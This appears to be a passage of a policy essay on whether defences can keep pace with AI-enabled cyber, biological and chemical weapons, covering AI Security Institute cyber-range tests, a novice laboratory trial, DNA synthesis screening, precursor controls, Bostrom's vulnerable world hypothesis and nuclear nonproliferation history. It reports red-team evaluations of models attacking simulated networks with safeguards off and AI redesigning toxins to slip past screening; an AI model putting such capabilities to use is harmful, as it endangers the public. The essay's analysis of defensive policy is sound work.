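The target seemed well protected and fell every time, which looks worrying, but several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. OpenAI's usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error gave the models access to internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. The network was smaller than a real company's, its patches were out of date, and nobody was watching it. The NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned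 that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. His second remark is probably the more important for a government planning its defences.

Zero Energy's defences also couldn't respond to attacks or adapt. A better test of offence dominance would give a defending team the same model and a few months to fix the weaknesses it found, then run the attack again. If Astra kept winning after several rounds, the case for offence dominance would be much stronger. AISI plans a version with better network isolation and separate starting positions inside and outside the network, which would fix the access problem but would not by itself test a defence that adapts.

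The tests support a firmer conclusion that W, the warning time, is shorter than the forecasters thought. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task which models complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier it had estimated eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Haigh expects open-weight models to have GPT-6.2 Astra's ability during 2027, which would put B between about six weeks and thirteen months from Astra's release in mid-November.

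### What defenders have managed so far

Defenders have some good results too. In a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, seven teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in software. By the final in August 2025 they had found 54 of the 70 flaws (77 per cent) and patched 43, at about $152 a fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. A year earlier they had found 37 per cent. But an attacker may need only one flaw, and the systems left 27 unpatched.

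Restricted models have since given some defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, some decades old. It kept the model from the public and gave software vendors access through Project Glasswing, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI tried something similar on a test copy of its own research platform and says its staff found and fixed several real problems in two weeks.

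These are encouraging, but they are mostly evidence about finding flaws. Vendors still have to write the patches and customers have to install them, which is why the NCSC warned organisations in *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (May 2026) to get ready for fixes to decades of neglected software. The most useful measure for governments would be the share of flaws found through early access that customers had fixed before a comparable open-weight model appeared.

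Records of actual attacks are hard to interpret. In the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. The previous year's review counted 204 nationally significant attacks. By this measure Britain became safer while AI hacking ability rose quickly. Perhaps defences improved, or perhaps few attackers had the best models yet. The period also ended before GPT-6 Astra's release. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that separate AI-assisted attacks have since targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British department. Governments could learn more from those incidents about the balance between attack and defence if investigators published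 how well each target had protected itself.

### What the laboratory trial found

The most direct evidence in biology comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either AI models from mid-2025 or the internet alone. The main outcome was whether participants completed the core sequence of tasks. About 5.2 per cent of the AI group did, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

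Those percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect on the main outcome. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and a later analysis pooling those tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success or greatly increased it.

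The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, and it fits what Aum's failures suggest about hands-on skill. It provides little evidence about models released since, or about how much chatbots help people who already have training. Governments could repeat the trial with each new generation of models, using harmless tasks and more participants. But the laboratory work takes months, so better models may have replaced the tested ones by the time the results are ready.

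### Choosing the warning signs in advance

A government that waits until a crisis to define failure will probably choose a definition that suits the policy it already prefers. It could instead agree beforehand on a few measurements and how to interpret them.

| Indicator | Defences are late | Offence may be dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Time until an open-weight model passes a fixed test | Shorter than the time needed to protect critical systems | Says little by itself |
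| Unpatched or unpatchable critical systems | Many remain when the buffer ends | Attacks succeed even where few remain |
| Cyber ranges with active, AI-equipped defenders | Attack success falls with each round of repairs | Attack success stays high after repeated repairs |
| Laboratory trials with novices | AI help rises before screening and detection are ready | AI help rises and countermeasures fail in exercises even with ample time |
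| Investigations of real attacks | Victims had neglected known precautions | Well-protected victims keep suffering serious harm |

Officials would need to set thresholds for each class of weapon and keep some tests secret so that developers could not train models to pass or fail them.

Any such system will produce false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that hardening is failing, and an indicator that catches 90 per cent of real failures also goes off 10 per cent of the time when nothing is wrong. When it goes off, the chance of real failure is only about 32 per cent. If a second indicator of the same quality also went off, the chance would rise to about 81 per cent, provided its errors were independent of the first's. Two hacking tests that share the same flaw would not raise it that far, but a range result and an investigation of real attacks might come closer.

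Acting on a 32 per cent chance that hardening is failing can still make sense. If restrictions cost C and would prevent a loss of L when hardening is failing, they are worth imposing once the probability of failure exceeds C/L. If the loss is twenty times the cost, that threshold is 5 per cent. But C is easy to underestimate, because restrictions on AI can slow the people writing patches and developing vaccines, which may cause the failure the government feared, and because a costly false alarm makes the next warning harder to believe. It seems sensible to take low-cost, temporary steps on weak evidence and to require much stronger evidence for anything lasting.

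Waiting for a catastrophe is an unreliable way to find out whether hardening is failing. If the chance of a mass-casualty attack were one in ten each year, a country would still have about a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one, so a quiet decade would be weak evidence of safety. Even an attack that killed thousands might not settle the question, because investigators would have to work out whether ordinary precautions could have stopped it while ministers were already under pressure to act.

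## Which policies remain if hardening fails?

A government that cannot protect every target can try to reduce the number of attacks. It can keep dangerous AI or the physical ingredients of weapons away from attackers, deter them, or catch them before they act. These options work against different attackers, and several become less effective as AI gets cheaper.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom explored this problem with a thought experiment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom imagines that anybody could instead cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, and that the physicist Leo Szilard discovers this in the 1930s.

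In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard discovers that a nuclear weapon can be made from glass, metal and a battery. He can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling some of them why. If he convinced the US government to ban nuclear physics outside its own laboratories, the expelled students would wonder what the secret was, some would guess correctly, and scientists abroad would discover it independently. Seizing the ingredients would hardly work either, because they are everywhere. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version, attackers destroy many cities, and the survivors live under strict surveillance without glass or electricity.

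Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball, meaning that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crime, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

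AI-enabled weapons could fit the hypothesis even if they were harder to make than the imaginary bomb. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device. But if the same team could spend that year making a biological agent that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably collapse within a few years.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that nobody has shown him a data series in which small groups gain the ability to do more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking or anything else. He also worries that focusing on extreme cases leads to bad policy. AISI's tests are now something like a data series for hacking ability, but they measure success in simulations, and the record of real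 attacks is still hard to interpret. Hanson's objection is a good reason to ask what would be lost by adopting each option if the danger never arrived.

### Bostrom's four responses

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technology, change people's motives, police preventively and strengthen global governance.

He rejects a general halt to technology because it would require ending nearly all invention and would itself be a catastrophe. But he supports giving up particularly dangerous lines of research. For example, he would discourage work on cheaper ways to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not be worth an easier route to a bomb. Governments already restrict some research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the director of the US National Institutes of Health,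 who says the policy rests partly on the principle that some research is too risky to pursue, such as dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities.

Targeted restriction suits specialised AI better than general AI. A government could limit a tool that designs proteins without affecting most other software, but a general model that helps with weapons also helps with medicine, programming and much else. Bostrom proposes differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This could help if defences would otherwise arrive too late. He accepts that it does not solve the problem if destruction keeps the advantage once both technologies are mature.

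Changing people's motives looks less promising. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows how many willing people it would take to devastate civilisation with a future weapon. If the number could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, each equally likely, halving the group prevents disaster only when the number needed falls between the group's old size and its new one. A halving covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of an order of magnitude, so the risk falls by about 10 per cent if the uncertainty covers three orders of magnitude and 5 per cent if it covers six.

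Motives matter more while few people have the necessary skill. If only specialists in certain laboratories could make a weapon, their employers could screen them closely. Bajema and Zarka add that national and global policies can influence intent. But AI may give people outside those laboratories the same ability, and screening the specialists would then protect less.

Preventive policing means stopping attackers before they act, including those no punishment would deter. Bostrom's extreme example is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious behaviour, and officials review what it flags. He calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output. AI would make such a system cheaper, so preventive policing might keep up with falling AI costs better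 than restrictions on models would. It would also be open to terrible abuse. Bostrom does not recommend building it, and says he has left most of the objections out of his analysis.

He argues that global governance is necessary because one country's failure could harm every other country. If a single attack could start a pandemic that killed billions, it would not be enough for most governments to police their own territory well. Effective global governance could also stop states from attacking each other, which domestic policing cannot do. Global governance suits AI-enabled weapons in principle, since models cross borders easily, but the world has not abolished nuclear weapons despite decades of obvious danger.

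Bostrom also argues that governments may need to prepare before they can see a specific threat, because treaties and surveillance systems take years to establish. Governments could build strong monitoring powers but leave them mostly unused until an emergency. That would shorten the delay, but a government could misuse the system once it existed. The less drastic options below are worth exhausting first.

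### Limiting access to AI models

Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, divide misuse into three stages: an attacker obtains a capability, uses it to cause harm, and faces the consequences. They generally prefer policies that act at the later stages, because blocking a capability also blocks legitimate uses. For example, a model that refused to discuss violence could not help a novelist write about a war. They think limits on capabilities are most justified when the possible harm is severe, other measures do not work well alone, and developers can restrict access narrowly. If hardening has failed, the case for limits depends mostly on how narrowly developers can restrict access.

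Companies can practise nonproliferation through restricted release, in which a developer keeps a model on its own servers and chooses who may use it, or which features they may use. Anthropic, for example, gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that the software developer Mozilla and the security company Palo Alto Networks used the model to find and patch flaws before attackers could exploit them. A few weeks' head start may have been enough for such companies.

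OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's cyber features instead of the whole model. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. With those safeguards off, Astra completed AISI's hardest simulated attack in every finished run, which gives some idea of what the restriction withholds.

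Restricted release can stop a criminal who can't build a comparable model. It also lets the developer look for suspicious use, close accounts and limit bulk collection of the model's answers for distillation. But restricted release doesn't affect other developers' models, and it fails if somebody steals the weights. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted them online. Keeping weights on company servers is safer than sending copies to researchers, but it still depends on the company's security.

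A head start of a few weeks or months would also help much less in biology, where defences take far longer to build, as Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out. Restricted release therefore works best for problems that the chosen users can fix quickly. It can also leave out defenders who are too small or obscure to get access.

In June 2026 the US government briefly took over these decisions. The White House set up a voluntary process for companies to share models with officials before release. Less than two weeks later it banned access to Mythos worldwide and blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model. It lifted both restrictions by the end of the month. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that such sudden bans could discourage developers from reporting dangerous findings. A company that discovered a biological risk might keep quiet if it expected officials to panic, leaving the government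 less time to prepare. Rules agreed in advance would reduce that danger.

Open release requires different rules, because the developer cannot recall a model and users can remove its safeguards. A government could ban the release of models above a set level of ability or require developers to get a licence. Licensing officials would have to test a model as if an attacker had already removed its safeguards. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that a dangerous but useful open model might never pass, and they want the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop suitable tests before a crisis. They also warn that licensing every new model could slow American companies, especially if the standards were unclear or officials applied them arbitrarily.

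A ban on open-weight models would affect anyone who relies on downloading a model, from a lone attacker to a state with a weak AI industry. It would also affect universities and small companies that use these models for ordinary work. An American ban alone would achieve little, because some of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies.

A ban on open-weight releases could still gain a lot of time. Open-weight models are now about four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. Without open releases, an attacker who could not steal a model would have to train one. At the middle rates given earlier, the training cost would take roughly 1.5 to 2.6 years to fall from $100 million to $1 million. A ban that nearly all leading developers obeyed might therefore lengthen the buffer by one or two years. After that, the ban would become harder to enforce because more developers could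 afford to train the model each year.

### Screening synthetic DNA

Attackers using cheap AI still need physical materials, and those materials may matter even more as models improve. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* summarises an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of transcripts from the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models. The models often gave novices incorrect advice, which was an obstacle in addition to any lack of hands-on skill. Better models could remove that obstacle, but attackers would still have to obtain the ingredients.

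Controlling ingredients works best when they are scarce and few legitimate customers need them, so it suits nuclear weapons well, biological weapons less well, and hacking very badly. For biology, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should sell DNA synthesis as a service, rather than anyone being able to buy a machine that makes DNA.

Many researchers buy DNA by sending a genetic sequence to a company, which manufactures it. Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes the screening process from a DNA supplier's perspective. The company compares the order with databases of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Many suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has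 a common screening protocol, but membership is voluntary. A company that skips the checks saves money and may win orders that a more careful competitor delays or refuses.

American policy on nucleic acid screening has developed slowly and mostly in response to events. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the effort to prevent misuse back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private organisations developed screening software in the mid-2000s. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records that the White House made screening a condition of federal life-science funding in April 2024, and that a May 2025 executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework.

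The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the order's deadline. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains that the new rules require anyone who receives federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, using a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also confirm their customers' identities, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep their records for at least eight years. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

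The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory. These machines may run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A rule that covered only commercial orders would become less useful as more laboratories bought their own machines. Violators can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

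However, the rules depend on federal money, so they do not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to join. A later president could also change the policy. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to all suppliers by combining two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197.

According to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), S. 3741 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis suppliers to screen both orders and customers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that the bill would cover all suppliers selling to American customers and subject them to audits and tests that imitate an attacker. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an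 open letter in favour of mandatory screening, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and by leaders of American DNA manufacturers.

California is considering its own bill. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins expects American market rules to influence suppliers elsewhere, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to comply. That could spread screening faster than a treaty, although it would not affect suppliers that don't sell to the American market.

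### Gaps in coverage and the effect of AI design

Screening fails if an attacker finds a supplier that does not check orders, or if a supplier checks an order and misses the danger. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of companies should screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent of providers should identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Current performance appears to be well short of these targets. A group led by Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that most of the suppliers it tested had filled orders that screening should have stopped.

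Even if the targets were met, some companies would still fill dangerous orders. If 80 per cent of companies screened, and 90 per cent of those recognised a dangerous order, 72 per cent of companies would stop it. An attacker who chose a company at random would have a 28 per cent chance of success, but one who knew which companies were careless could order from one of them. This is why Monrad and colleagues want official disclosures to leave some uncertainty about who might fill a dangerous order. Mandatory reporting also helps, because each failed attempt can alert the police instead of just sending the attacker to another supplier.

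AI makes dangerous orders harder to detect for systems that compare orders with lists of known threats. Gammack warns that AI can redesign a sequence to look unfamiliar but keep its dangerous function. AI might also help somebody divide a design into parts that each look harmless. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign harmful proteins on a computer and tested whether screening programs detected them. Some programs missed many of the redesigned versions. After software updates, they detected about 97 per cent of the designs that the researchers judged most likely to work.

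That result is encouraging, but it covers only variants of known proteins. A new design might not resemble any dangerous sequence in a database, so screening software would have to predict what the sequence does. Developers can also use AI to make that prediction, and NTI wants NIST to test their systems against AI-designed sequences. Screening is thus partly another contest between attack and defence, but here the defender controls the synthesis machine and can refuse or delay an order.

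Customer checks are less vulnerable to cleverly designed orders, because they depend on who is buying as well as what they buy. They can reveal a false identity, a laboratory that does not exist or a purpose that makes no sense. They are weaker against an insider with a genuine job and plausible research. Record-keeping might still help investigators connect several orders that no single employee found suspicious.

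DNA screening also does not secure pathogens that laboratories already hold or recover material that someone has already bought. Border checks provide only limited protection. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but lack standard procedures for identifying it. Unlabelled genetic material made in a laboratory can look routine.

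Screening will probably weaken more slowly than model restrictions, but it will weaken if DNA synthesis becomes easy without regulated suppliers or machines. Bajema and Zarka identify gene synthesis and 3D printing as technologies that could turn AI's digital abilities into physical weapons. A government that relies on inputs staying scarce therefore has to watch the price of laboratory automation as well as AI.

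### Controlling precursor chemicals

A precursor is a chemical used to make another, such as a medicine, a pesticide or a weapon. Controls on weapons precursors have a firmer legal basis than DNA screening. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, divides the chemicals it lists into three schedules by their danger and legitimate uses. Member governments must regulate these chemicals, declare certain activities to inspectors and limit trade with countries outside the treaty. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement among more than 40 governments, coordinates export licences for precursors and some equipment.

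Control lists let a supplier quickly tell whether a product needs a licence. Many governments also have catch-all controls, which cover unlisted items when an exporter knows or suspects that the buyer wants them for a weapon. These depend much more on the seller's judgement. Aum Shinrikyo bought chemicals through companies it controlled, so a seller who only confirmed that the buyer was a registered business could have missed the danger. It would be better for sellers to check whether the quantity and stated use fit that business.

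Trade controls do not secure chemicals where they are made and stored. A separate US programme required high-risk chemical sites to protect themselves against theft and attack, but Congress let its authority lapse in July 2023. Even a long-established physical control can end for political reasons while the chemicals remain just as dangerous.

AI design creates much the same problem for chemical lists as for DNA screening. Anderljung and Hazell describe researchers who used a drug-discovery model to generate more than 40,000 potential toxins, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. A predicted toxin is still far from being a weapon, because someone has to make it. Existing controls will continue to help if new toxins require the same scarce precursors as old ones. They will help much less if AI finds ways to make toxins from common industrial chemicals, because governments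 cannot closely investigate everyone who buys them.

Physical controls therefore work well against some weapons and poorly against others. They constrain individuals and groups more than states, which can build their own supply chains. They would also stop an unauthorised AI system that needed physical materials, if suppliers checked automated orders as carefully as orders from people.

### Deterring and finding attackers

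Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack. If investigators can do this reliably, states and groups that want to survive have more reason not to attack. A government may also be less willing to supply or shelter terrorists if investigators could trace a weapon to its territory.

Biological attacks are still hard to attribute. Anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, and the FBI took almost seven years to name its main suspect, who died before prosecutors could charge him. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense warns that the United States, despite progress since 2001, is not fully ready to identify the next attacker. The commission thinks AI might help attackers design agents that existing methods cannot trace, but could also help investigators.

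Cheaper AI also increases the number of suspects. Suppose five groups could have made a weapon, and each is equally likely to be guilty. Investigators then find evidence that is 100 times as likely if a particular group is guilty as if it is innocent. That group's probability of guilt rises from 20 to about 96 per cent. If 10,000 groups could have made the weapon, the same evidence raises the probability from 0.01 to about 1 per cent. Better forensic evidence could compensate, but it would have to keep improving as more groups became able to build weapons.

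Even perfect attribution would not deter everyone. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation despite the harm to themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and the certainty of capture might not stop them. Punishment is also poorly suited to deterring unauthorised AI systems. Deterrence is still important against states, partly because they can most easily overcome controls on models and materials.

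Surveillance is meant to find attackers before they act. Monitoring a whole population produces many false alarms because plotters are rare. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, including 50 who are planning a mass-casualty attack. A very accurate system, which identified 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of other people, would flag about 50 plotters and 50,000 innocent people, or about a thousand innocent people for each plotter. Bostrom imagines that, after the destruction of a few cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for each real plotter, a tenth of that ratio.

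Controls on physical inputs could greatly reduce the number of people who need to be monitored. If every plotter had to buy a regulated ingredient, and only 50,000 people bought it each year, the same system would flag about 50 plotters and 50 innocent customers. Investigators could look closely at each case without watching the whole country. This is a reason to combine surveillance with input controls rather than build anything like Bostrom's panopticon.

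Cheap AI makes it easier for police to process information, but it may also increase the number of people who could carry out an attack. A company may notice suspects' requests when they use a model on its servers, but police lose that source of information if suspects run an open-weight model at home. It also matters who would control stronger surveillance powers, and that question gets harder as the number of potential suspects rises.

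### Halting development and agreeing global rules

A halt to frontier development would prevent companies from training more capable models. If it came before anyone had created a dangerous capability, it would keep that capability from everyone, including states and AI systems acting without authorisation. The halt would also delay useful discoveries and improvements in defence.

A halt would not remove capabilities that already exist. If only the leading companies stopped, their followers would keep catching up, and defenders with access to private models would gradually lose their advantage. A lasting halt would have to cover followers and possibly the research that makes smaller training runs more effective. Limits on AI chips and a draft ban on superintelligence are attempts to make such a halt enforceable. Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that leading AI companies have suggested a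 coordinated slowdown but acknowledge that none could achieve it alone.

Under a global nonproliferation regime, governments would agree to control dangerous models and materials at home, check whether other members were doing the same and respond to violations. The regime could reach attackers in many countries, but its effect on individuals would depend on how well each government enforced the rules.

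Even a small chance of failure in each country could add up to a large chance that at least one fails. If each of 190 countries independently had a 99 per cent chance of preventing every serious violation on its territory in a given year, the chance that all of them succeeded would be 0.99^190, or about 15 per cent. A regime would work better if it concentrated on inputs that only a few countries or companies could supply, since fewer governments would then have to perform almost perfectly. AI models become less suitable for this kind of control as AI gets cheaper.

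### Temporary and lasting measures

Felix Choussat's *AI and Cheap Weapons* distinguishes measures that delay the spread of a capability from measures that could control it permanently. A leading country can delay the spread by protecting model weights, keeping better algorithms secret and restricting chip exports. These measures withhold the country's own technology, so they stop working once other developers create an equivalent. Permanent control also requires enforcement against developers who would otherwise create one, through trade penalties or, at the extreme, sabotage.

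Temporary measures can still be valuable. If secrecy slowed the yearly fall in training costs from twentyfold to sixfold, they would take about a year longer to fall a hundredfold. That could be enough time to patch important software or install outbreak detectors, but governments would have to start the work at once.

Choussat's distinction is less clear for physical inputs. Withholding DNA from a suspicious customer still works after somebody trains a better model, so it can last longer than withholding AI. But it requires enforcement against suppliers that refuse to screen, and it could fail if new machines let attackers make DNA without a supplier. Lasting measures also require continued funding and political support. For an offence-dominant biological or chemical weapon, controlling scarce inputs is probably the best place to start, with international enforcement to stop attackers from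 buying them elsewhere. For an offence-dominant cyber weapon, there may be no comparable input, so a lasting policy would have to control models, computing hardware or people much more tightly.

| Option | Attackers it reaches best | As AI gets cheaper | If defences are late | If offence is dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access to models | Novices and most criminals | Weakens as other developers catch up | Gives selected defenders time for quick fixes | Only delays attacks |
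| Limits on open release | Anyone unable to train or steal a model | Weakens as more developers can afford training | Could add a year or two with wide international support | Only delays attacks unless enforcement keeps expanding |
| Control of physical inputs | Individuals and groups seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Can last while inputs remain scarce and screening improves | Reduces attacks while defenders prepare | Best basis for lasting restraint where scarce inputs exist; little use against hacking |
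| Attribution and punishment | States and groups that want to survive | Weakens as the number of suspects grows | Discourages some attacks | Leaves attackers who do not fear punishment |
| Surveillance | Individuals and groups within a well-policed country | Monitoring gets cheaper, but more people may need watching | Most useful when tied to suspicious purchases | Might be necessary in extreme cases, at great cost to freedom |
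| Halt to frontier development | Everyone, if the capability does not yet exist | Weakens unless it also covers followers | Buys time but may slow defensive research | Works only if it starts early and lasts |
| Global nonproliferation regime | Attackers in every country that enforces it | Gets harder to enforce if it relies on controlling models | Makes national delays harder to avoid | Probably necessary for lasting control |

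## Have weapons treaties survived cheaper technology?

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that the world might have ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Today it has nine: Russia, the United States, France, the United Kingdom, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The engineering behind a bomb has become much easier since then, so the nuclear nonproliferation regime is the longest test so far of whether governments can stop a weapon from spreading once the technology gets cheap. However, the regime may deserve less credit for the small number of nuclear states than its supporters think.

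### How the nuclear regime works

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, members keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members, including the five, commit to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced in 2003 that it was leaving, which the treaty allows on three months' notice.

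The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members keep the promise. Its inspectors compare a country's records of nuclear material with what they find at its plants, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. These checks are known as safeguards. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that safeguards concentrate on uranium and plutonium because making weapons material usually takes large plants or produces detectable emissions, while a country can do the final work on a bomb in a small laboratory.

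Countries that sell nuclear technology also require export licences. Researchers at King's College London point out that safeguards and export controls reinforce each other. If a country reports selling equipment that the buyer never declares, the IAEA can ask why.

Security guarantees and coercion, which are not part of the treaty, have done much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend Japan and West Germany, which gave them less reason to want their own bombs, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up weapons work. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

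### Why so few countries have the bomb

Six countries have built their first nuclear weapon since Kennedy's warning, about one a decade, and only North Korea has done so since 1990. One of the six, South Africa, later dismantled its bombs. Researchers have four main explanations for the slow pace: most governments don't want the bomb, alliances make it unnecessary, building one is too hard, and controls work.

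There is good evidence for the explanation that countries lacked demand for the weapons. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany as countries that only explored a weapons programme, and Brazil and Argentina as countries that went somewhat further before stopping. He attributes their restraint largely to the lack of a clear motive. Japan, Australia and West Germany were American allies, so the alliance explanation fits those cases equally well. Sweden and Switzerland were neutral, so alliances cannot explain every case.

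Great-power pressure probably mattered too. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-9* (2019), the political scientist Andrew Coe argues that the Soviet Union and the United States "colluded" to stop other countries getting nuclear weapons. If he is right, the nonproliferation regime depended on both rivals wanting to keep the number of nuclear states small, and American policy alone would have achieved less.

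In 1963, technical difficulty was a strong explanation for why so few states had nuclear weapons, but it has weakened since. If it had been the main barrier, the number of nuclear states should have risen sharply once the weapons became easier to build. The gas centrifuge provides something close to an experiment on this.

### The gas centrifuge

Natural uranium contains very little of the isotope that bombs need, so a country making a bomb from uranium must enrich it, which means raising that isotope's share. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning. The older method, gaseous diffusion, required enormous plants.

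American officials recognized early that gas centrifuges were a proliferation risk. Burr's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* reports that the United States opposed a Brazilian attempt to buy West German centrifuges in 1954, and agreed with its allies in 1960 to keep centrifuge research secret. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* reports that the Commission's staff thought secrecy could restrict only the latest advances, so an international system would also need safeguards on exported centrifuges and controls on the uranium trade.

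R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and former State Department adviser, argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that the barrier these officials were defending had since disappeared. He concluded that nearly any state could build the basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes a passage comparing early enrichment, which used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, with what was possible by the 1960s. By then, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough material for a bomb a year, fitted in a school cafeteria and ran on one diesel generator. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

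Kemp's evidence came from the history of about twenty national programmes, interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, and once-secret American and British studies. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 13 of 20 that had no outside help. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Running a research programme remained difficult, and Libya and possibly Iraq seem to have failed at it.

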